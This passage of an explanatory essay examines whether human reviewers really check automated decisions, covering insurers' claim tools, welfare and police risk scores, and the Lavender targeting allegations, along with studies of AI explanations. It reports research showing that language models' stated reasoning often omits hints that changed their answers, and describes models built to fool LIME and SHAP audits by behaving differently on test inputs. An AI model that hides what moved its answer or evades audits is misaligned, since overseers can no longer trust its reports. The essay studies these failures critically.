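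Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that describing its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, which come from a company spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors said the numbers represented denials.

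Members of Cigna's plans are suing over PXDX in California. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

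### Targets tied to agreement at UnitedHealth

A reviewer who does have the records may still approve the output if her own job depends on agreeing with it. The insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. A case manager, often a therapist by training, runs the tool, collects the medical records and decides whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop. A physician then makes the final decision.

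Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool for the health news site STAT in a 2023 series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. Internal documents showed that naviHealth expected case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimates in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. If the tool allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for 101 days between them. A case manager who thought one patient needed five extra days would have to cut four days from the other nine patients' stays or miss her target.

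Such a target would be hard to meet honestly even if the tool were right on average. If, for illustration, the average estimate were 17 days and patients' real needs typically differed from the estimate by eight days in either direction, chance alone would typically move the total for 100 patients by about 5%. A case manager who judged every patient on the merits would therefore often miss a 1% target by chance, while one who followed the tool would always meet it.

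Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing a target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, lost her job for missing targets and paperwork deadlines. Most requests for a longer stay failed, and some case managers were reluctant to make them. If a patient appealed, supervisors wanted to know why the patient had not been ready to go home. One case manager, who had 27 patients and had recently had 40, said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

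In an earlier case, from 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director concluded that she had recovered enough to lose her cover, and recorded the estimate as a reason. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the seventeenth day, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The decision came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and before the targets that Ross and Herman found, so those targets cannot explain it.

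UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses the tool to refuse care or rewards employees for doing so. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it considers many factors when it assesses staff. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one metric among several, drew on company-wide data and did not apply to individual patients' care. But the medical director works from records a case manager has assembled, and sees a request for more days only if the case manager makes one. Pressure on the case manager can therefore affect the decisions of a medical director who has no target.

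The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Its coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and Judge John Tunheim let the families argue that the company broke this promise by using AI instead. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company also had to produce records on how the staff who make recommendations about care are evaluated, paid and disciplined, but it could withhold the source code.

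UnitedHealth had objected that some of the families' requests about the tool's development rested on the "faulty premise" that the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Elkins left the question of whether it does for later. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the families were still opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence about premiums (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

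### What successful appeals can show

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case attribute a "90% error rate" to nH Predict, as Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reported when they sued. That rate is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. On those figures, 20 of every 10,000 patients who received a denial appealed, and 18 of them won. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials overall, but some of the sickest patients may have had the strongest cases and been too weak to appeal.

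The same newsletter cites federal investigators as finding that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. In nearly all of these cases, someone who looked again disagreed with the physician who had signed the denial. The figure is weaker evidence about the tool, and it can't be used to calculate how often physicians catch the tool's errors. Appeals reveal only some of the errors that physicians missed and none that they caught, because a wrong recommendation that a physician caught would never have become a denial.

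Denial rates also don't show how closely physicians checked the recommendations. In her March order, Elkins cited *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, for the finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The new denials might reflect stricter recommendations that physicians examined and accepted, or recommendations that they did not examine. The staff records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce could help distinguish the two.

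### Welfare and police officials who can overrule a score

Public officials with the power to overrule a score have also seldom used it. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. People in the third profile, classed as furthest from work, could get very little. A clerk asked the questions, the software calculated the profile, and the clerk could change the result. Clerks changed fewer than one result in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

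If the software put even 5% of people in the wrong profile, the clerks corrected at most about a fifth of its mistakes. No audit established that error rate, and it is unclear what would make a profile wrong, since it was partly a decision about who deserved help. The clerks rarely changed a result because they had little time to think about each one, many believed that the computer was objective, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had not given the profiling a proper basis in statute. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019, leaving job-centre staff to choose help for each person without them.

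The clerks' fear was reasonable. An official who changes a correct result can be blamed for the mistake, but one who leaves a wrong result alone can blame the computer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the same incentive in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be correct. They may also feel unqualified to challenge outputs that draw on specialised data. Officials can therefore have the formal power to reject a recommendation but strong reasons not to use it.

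Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who had reported violence by a partner would suffer more of it. Police officers answered a questionnaire, and the software assigned a level from "negligible" to "extreme" that determined how much protection she received. Eticas, an organisation in Barcelona that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. Some of that agreement was compulsory, because officers could raise the level but not lower it.

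The dangerous errors were risk levels that were too low, which officers could correct. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that a judicial review had examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Spanish officials told the newspaper that they trained police to overrule the software when the evidence called for it. As with the insurance appeals, the killings show only one side of the officers' record, because they exclude any woman who survived because an officer raised her level and she received extra protection. In January 2025 the ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2, which no longer has the "negligible" level.

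### When disagreeing takes more work

Some of the pressure to agree comes from the design of the review form. Approval often takes one click, whereas a rejection may require an explanation or a corrected answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse-gas emissions that had supposedly come from an AI system. They had to say whether each figure was correct. Half could reject a figure by clicking "incorrect", while the rest also had to enter the right one.

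The researchers had written the AI's answers, so they knew which were wrong. They used the first three tables to create a good or bad impression of the AI and measured performance on the other seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group. When Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics, accuracy did not differ between the groups.

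In their abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasise that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more errors. The full results are less negative, because the extra work made people agree more whether or not the AI was right. Some may have accepted a figure to avoid the work, while others may have looked for the right answer and found that the AI had already given it. Either way, the shift matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a benefits office asks an officer for two paragraphs to overturn a refusal but nothing to uphold it, the office can expect more wrongful refusals to get through, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

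The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Similarly, an officer could confirm in seconds that the £600 credit appears in the bank records, but it is harder to decide whether a loan repayment counts as income, and the claimant's money depends on that decision.

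Time on the screen was a poor guide to whether a participant had made the right decision. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. A log showing 55 seconds per case is therefore not proof that a review took place, though 1.2 seconds is too short for a real one.

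A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Participants who saw three errors in the three opening tables were hardly more suspicious afterwards. Those who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through, although fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. Managers who assign AI enthusiasts to review its output may therefore be choosing the people least likely to catch its mistakes.

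Most of the figures that counted in this experiment were wrong, which would be very unusual in a working system. Rarer errors are probably harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for targets in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same is true of reviewing AI output, reviewers will miss a larger share of the software's errors as it becomes more accurate.

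### Clinicians with wrong advice in front of them

Online workers have little training and little at stake, so experiments with professionals are a better test of what a qualified signatory does. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, cited by the EDPS, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested categories, supposedly from an AI system, on the standard scale from normal to highly suspicious. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

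Dratsch and colleagues knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could measure how often radiologists erred when given a wrong suggestion, which an agreement rate does not show. Experience clearly helped, but even the best group erred on more than half of these cases. The radiologists had the image and the training to read it, and they were not under pressure to deny 50 claims in ten seconds, so missing files and impossible workloads cannot fully explain poor review. The suggestion itself seems to have changed what they concluded from the image.

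Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on written drafts. Many American doctors answer patients' questions through online portals, some of which now offer replies written by a language model for the doctor to edit and send. The researchers gave 20 primary-care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 patient messages and draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors that could have harmed a patient. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and one of the 20 addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

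Doctors may take more care with real patients they know than with a simulated inbox, or less care on a busy afternoon when nobody is studying them. With 20 participants and four errors, the exact rates are uncertain. But a doctor who sends a draft unedited has adopted its explanation as well as its advice, and the patient will reasonably read both as the doctor's own thinking.

### Approving targets in Gaza

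A serious allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army had relied on its list after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. They also said that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

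If that account is accurate, the check could catch an error only when the target was a woman, since the armed groups' fighters are men. It would miss every man whom the system had confused with a militant or who merely behaved like one in the data. Spending longer confirming the target's sex would not have revealed these errors.

The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions in international law and its own directives. The two accounts differ on whether anyone examined the evidence before the final approval. Twenty seconds might be enough for a last check if an analyst had already verified a person's identity and role from several sources, but it was the only human review if Lavender's score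 was the main evidence.

The law of war sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty customary law, which binds every state. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, so a commander under fire may have to act on very little information.

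A commander with more time has more to consider. He needs to know what evidence links the person to an armed group, how reliable it is, and whether someone could check further before the strike. The protocol requires him to treat the person as a civilian in case of doubt. He must also consider who else is likely to be there, whether another weapon or another hour would spare them, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. At best, he can answer part of the first question from a score. Abraham's sources said that the army often struck the men on the list at home at night. If so, it would often be hard to argue that there was no time to check, and the presence of families would make the other questions pressing.

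Later work has added more analysis than direct evidence about these approvals. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, including Lavender, and warned that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its account of Lavender drew largely on public statements, press reports and interviews. Neither Abraham's sources nor the military published a log showing what an officer opened before approving a strike. The 20-second figure still rests on testimony from people in a position to know, and the military disputes it.

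### Green's critique of human oversight

Governments have often treated human review as the remedy for flawed algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that take this approach. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, since experiments show that they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that, by assuming people can do this, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they should not use, and they shift the blame for failures to the staff at the end of the process.

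Even a poor reviewer can reduce errors, but more errors can remain overall if the agency accepts worse software because someone will check it. Suppose an officer catches a third of the software's errors, about the share that doctors caught in Biro's study, and never overrules a correct recommendation. If the software is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, she reduces the errors to about 3.3, a real gain for the people concerned. But if the agency buys software with a 10% error rate only because an officer will check the output, about 6.7 errors remain in every 100 cases, more than the 5 it would have had using the better software without an officer. Green's second criticism depends on how often agencies reason this way, which is harder to establish than reviewers' failures in experiments.

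Green's first criticism may also be too general. Cigna's figures don't measure how well a doctor would review a claim with the patient's records and half an hour to read them, and Dratsch's most experienced radiologists resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions. Some reviewers do catch errors under some conditions, and Green's proposal allows for this. He would have an agency justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny before the system goes live. The EDPS has a similar suspicion of oversight, and where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding on its own and to design the oversight accordingly.

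## How AI explanations become the reviewer's reasons

The doctors who sent Biro's faulty drafts unedited passed on the software's explanation along with its advice. Reviewers can also pass on the software's explanation when they write the message themselves. Suppose a bank's software recommends declining a loan and shows "short time in current job" beneath the recommendation. The loan officer finds this plausible, since people in new jobs sometimes lose them. She approves the refusal and writes to the applicant that she declined the loan because he has been in his job for only eight months.

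If the officer looked up his start date and judged eight months too short, the software only drew her attention to something she then weighed herself. If she merely thought the words sounded right, she has passed on a reason she never assessed. Either way, something else may have produced the recommendation, which would make the explanation unfaithful. The officer can't detect this by reading the explanation, because reading it only lets her judge whether it is plausible.

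### Feature attributions

A person can read a short decision tree and see why it gave a particular output, but can't do this with a neural network that has millions of parameters. Developers therefore often fit a second, simpler model to the network's outputs and use it to explain them. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) calls models that people can read directly "interpretable" and those that need a second model "explainable". The second model usually provides a feature attribution, a list of inputs with a number for how much each contributed to the output.

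Two well-known methods are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. LIME makes many copies of the applicant's record with some details altered, and runs each copy through the original model. It then looks for a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that gives similar results. If *f* is the original model and *z* an altered copy, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

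Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how far *g* differs from *f*, and π(z) makes copies count more when they resemble the applicant's real record. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps *g* simple. The weights in *g* are the explanation.

In its simplest form, SHAP starts from a comparison case, swaps in the applicant's details one at a time, and measures how much each swap changes the output. A detail's effect can depend on the order of the swaps, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

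Both methods can name a factor that did not produce the output. Suppose the bank's software first declines anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. It then checks how long the remaining applicants have been in their jobs, and declines anyone with less than a year. This applicant spends 45% of his income on debt payments and has been in his job for eight months. The software declined him because of his debt payments, without checking his time in the job.

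SHAP might compare him with someone who has low debts and a long-standing job. Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the possible combinations are:

| Debts | Time in job | Software's output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 0 (approve) |
| High | Long | 1 (decline) |
| Low | Short | 1 (decline) |
| High | Short | 1 (decline) |

When SHAP swaps in the applicant's debts and job one at a time, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. The first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each factor ½. A weighted sum fitted to the four rows, as in LIME, also gives the two factors equal weight. The job gets half the credit even though the software never checked it, and the officer might choose to cite the job in her letter.

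The arithmetic is correct. A short time in the job would have been enough for a refusal by itself, but the methods use only which inputs go with which outputs, so they can't show which of two sufficient factors produced the refusal. The counterfactual test has the same problem with an officer who would have refused on either of two grounds.

Suppose a second bank declines only applicants who have both high debts and a short time in their job. The first swap changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each factor again averages ½. Officers at the two banks would see identical attributions for this applicant, but if he paid off his debts, only the second bank would lend to him.

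Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that uses a neural network to select students. A linear rule that correctly explains why the network rejected one student would have admitted another student whom the network also rejected. The school can give the second student a different rule, but the two rules would be incompatible, and the students may find out if they compare explanations.

A dishonest lender could exploit LIME and SHAP to hide discrimination. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) noticed that many of the altered copies these methods use do not look like real people, and built models that could recognise them. The models discriminated against real people but scored the artificial copies on a harmless factor. LIME and SHAP then often pointed to the harmless factor, including in tests with credit data.

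### Rationales written by a language model

A language model can write a full paragraph of explanation instead of a list of numbers, sometimes to explain another system's output. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, combined the two kinds of explanation. Sharma gave a language model the details of uncertain transactions, a conventional classifier's score for each and the largest SHAP attributions for that score. The model could also look at connected accounts and similar past cases before giving a verdict and a written rationale.

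The language model was right in 65.0% of a balanced sample of these cases, compared with 71.7% for the classifier. When the two disagreed, the language model had usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. It gave a coherent rationale for each of these errors, so anyone relying on the rationales to spot them would have found a reasonable-looking case for the wrong decision. The data were synthetic, however, and no human reviewer took part.

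In other systems, the language model makes the recommendation itself. Suppose a loan file contains a note from the branch manager saying "I'd decline this one." The model recommends refusal and writes two paragraphs about the applicant's eight months in his job, without mentioning the note. If someone deletes the note and runs the file again, the model recommends approval. The short time in the job was therefore not enough for a refusal, and the rationale left out the note that changed the recommendation.

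Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that recognising a cat may be like having a gut instinct, and that explaining it afterwards is a different task. Nicholson Price, who reviewed Babic and Cohen's article for Jotwell in 2025, extended their criticism to chatbots. He wrote that users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but they may not be able to trust its reply.

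Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer can depend on the written steps, which makes the reasoning seem more trustworthy, but the answer can also depend on something the steps leave out.

### How often stated reasoning omits what moved the answer

The branch manager's note resembles a standard test of faithfulness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

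"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer cannot assume that a long rationale is complete.

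Other experiments used no planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 0.04% when it reasoned before answering. In a study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), models screened job applicants, and interview rates differed by as much as 12% across race and gender. The models' written reasoning mentioned neither race nor gender.

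The omission rate depends heavily on how the model has to use the information. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a version of the hint experiment with clues that models could use only by working through them in writing, and the models almost always revealed that they had used the clues. On this evidence, a model that adds up an applicant's debts from thirty bank statements will probably show its calculations. The branch manager's note is more worrying because a model can follow it without working anything out in writing.

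These models are well behind the strongest systems, and the rates may not hold for their successors, so a bank would have to test the model it uses. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without access to the model's internals. For each factor that an explanation names, the method measures how often changing the factor changes the output (its necessity) and how often keeping it preserves the output (its sufficiency). The paper tests the method on two synthetic tasks, recommending financial advisers to clients and judging whether prompts were harmful.

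These scores show a difference between the two imaginary banks that the attributions do not show. At the first bank, giving the applicant a long-standing job would not change the refusal, because his debts are still too high, so time in the job has a necessity of 0. Lowering his debts while keeping his time in the job short would still lead to a refusal, so its sufficiency is 1. At the second bank, its necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0. The applicant could learn from the scores whether he must fix one problem or both. But the scores for debts at the first bank are also 0 and 1, so they do not show which factor the software looked at.

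*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar idea to an investigator's explanations of a language model's behaviour. One investigation traced a model's mistake about a mathematical function to the function's parameter names, and renaming them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often the model made the mistake. The paper scores explanations by the results of such edits because many are compelling but probably wrong in part. A loan officer who reviews a file once has no such results to check an explanation against.

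### What explanations do to acceptance

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to reject an AI's recommendation. They used tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. Participants and the AI were about equally accurate on their own. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not make them more accurate together, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

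Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cited this study in *To Trust or to Think* as one of several in which explanations did little to reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people still made worse decisions on average than they would have made alone.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that tested the kind of prose language models write. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries to a competition for early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and the rest also saw a written rationale.

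In Lane and colleagues' working paper, evaluators who had AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, and the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. Most of this increase occurred even without a rationale. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators who never saw the recommendations would have agreed with them 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for those who saw them, with or without a rationale. Okoone is a consultancy writing about someone else's research, and its rounded figures may hide a difference of a few points between the latter two groups.

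The rationale seems to have mattered more for subjective criteria. An earlier version of the research, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found that evaluators followed recommendations on these criteria 12 percentage points more often when the AI gave a rationale. There was no significant difference on objective criteria. An evaluator can settle an objective question by looking at the entry, but has less to check a fluent argument against when judging whether an idea is promising.

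Lane and colleagues' conclusions about decision quality changed between versions of their paper. In 2025 they reported that both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it, and that the rationale added nothing. In the newest version, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Evaluators who read rationales rejected more entries that an expert panel wanted to advance, and were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The panel's opinion is an imperfect standard for untried ideas, but the result should concern lenders, because most of the rationales their officers read would accompany a recommendation to refuse.

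An officer who checks whether each rationale is plausible may still be swayed, because reading a rationale can change what she finds plausible. In *Everything is Plausible* (2026), Shramay Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, which require no special expertise. On average, people rated an answer higher after reading a language model's argument for it and lower after reading an argument against it. If a paragraph can change people's views about everyday matters, an officer who has just read two paragraphs about unstable employment may judge eight months in a job differently than she would have before.

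An explanation can lead people to reject more AI recommendations without making them better at choosing which ones to reject. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

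Reviewers may also choose not to see an explanation that could trouble them. In an experiment by Alex Chan, participants acted as loan officers, and an AI system classified one borrower in each pair as having less than a 10% risk of default and the other more than 90%. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports that participants could follow the system's recommendation, approve both loans, or ask to see which factors it had used before making a decision. The loans were real ones of $10,000, and some participants earned a higher bonus if the borrower had repaid. According to the summary in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), people avoided examining the AI's rationale when doing so caused moral discomfort. An officer who does this can still write "high risk of default" in her letter and truthfully say she never saw the software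 use the applicant's race.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations have worked better when they gave people a quick way to check the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made it easy to see whether the AI's route worked, people relied less on wrong answers. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos contrasts this with an earlier reading task in which studying the explanation was as hard as doing the task, and says she was not surprised that people accepted the AI's answer.

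Professionals can benefit from explanations too. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software marked the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction than when it gave only the prediction. They followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. A radiologist can check whether the marked area contains a lesion even if the mark is a poor account of how the software reached its prediction.

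Telling people what to look for is not enough if they can't judge what they find. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether short texts came from a person or an AI. Language models gave the volunteers lists of features to look for but no verdict. Across 21,263 decisions, the volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, little better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts and 41.2% of the AI ones.

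Shu and colleagues then trained a model to predict how people would decide after reading an explanation, and used it to train a second model to write explanations that led to correct decisions. Accuracy with these explanations was 63.7%, at least 8 percentage points higher than with explanations from other training methods, including one that rewarded explanations an AI judge preferred. There is no matching figure for volunteers who had no explanations, so the 51.3% does not show that ordinary explanations did harm. But the improvement suggests that developers who want useful explanations should measure how accurately people decide with them rather than how much anyone likes them.

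The loan officer can easily check "monthly debt payments of £1,350 on an income of £3,000" against the applicant's bank statements, but she can't easily check "unstable employment profile" against them. If she checks the payments and concludes that they are too high, she has her own reason for the refusal. But she has not confirmed that the debts produced the recommendation, because the statements contain no information about the software.

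### Whether people notice the influence

An officer who knows that a rationale has swayed her can allow for it, but she may not notice its influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side in its suggestions. Their posts leaned towards that side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased or had influenced them.

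Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same pattern with other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect on their opinions. The suggestions contained arguments, and it is reasonable to be persuaded by a good one, but the information in the suggestions did not fully account for the shift.

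Distrusting the AI doesn't seem to protect people from its influence either. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which participants without AI advice chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Even those who rated its advice as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias. They may have sincerely believed that they gave the advice little weight. An officer influenced by an AI could likewise be sincere in writing "I reached my own view" in the case record.

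People are better at recognising that a text is not theirs than at noticing that it has changed their opinion. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues had participants write postcards with a language model that imitated their style. Participants generally did not feel that they owned the AI's text, yet they often named themselves as the author and did not credit the AI. The two studies were small, with 30 and 96 participants, and a postcard is more casual than an official letter. But together with the experiments on opinions, they suggest that an officer who pastes an AI's rationale into a letter may know that she did not write it but not notice that it changed her mind.

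### The dispute over insincere explanations

Babic and Cohen call methods such as LIME and SHAP "insincere-by-design". In one of their illustrations, a prisoner who has been refused parole asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, sees that everyone who received parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that his lack of one was the reason. The clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who received parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions just as well.

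The analogy understates what LIME and SHAP can do. The clerk can't ask the judge to decide the case again with a different shirt, but LIME can change one detail of a record and run the model again. If the model ignores the shirt's colour, changing it will make no difference, and the colour's weight in the explanation should be close to zero. The methods can still mislead as the first bank's attribution does, by crediting a factor that would have been enough to produce the decision but that the software never reached. The clerk is a better analogy for a language model that explains a decision afterwards without running any further tests.

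Babic and Cohen consider an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who also uses the example of a loan. Hadfield argues that the bank owes a refused applicant a justification that follows the community's rules. In her view, the bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income or a poor credit score, even if that reason did not produce the refusal. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen had earlier argued that judges, too, need only sincerely believe that their stated reasons justify the decision.

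Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason usually want the actual one. They imagine a man who turns down a date by saying he never dates anyone under six feet tall, and then appears with a shorter partner. He explains that height is a permissible reason to reject someone, though it wasn't his. Nobody would accept this as sincere. He misled the person who asked, but the example doesn't settle what a bank owes an applicant. Nobody has a right to a date, so a justification for being turned down is of little use except as information about the other person's motives. An applicant, like the benefits claimant, can use a justifying reason to contest the refusal.

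Babic and Cohen moved closer to Hadfield's position in *Justifiability and AI*, their later article with Savulescu. The two articles can be reconciled if the bank does not present its justification as an account of how the software works.

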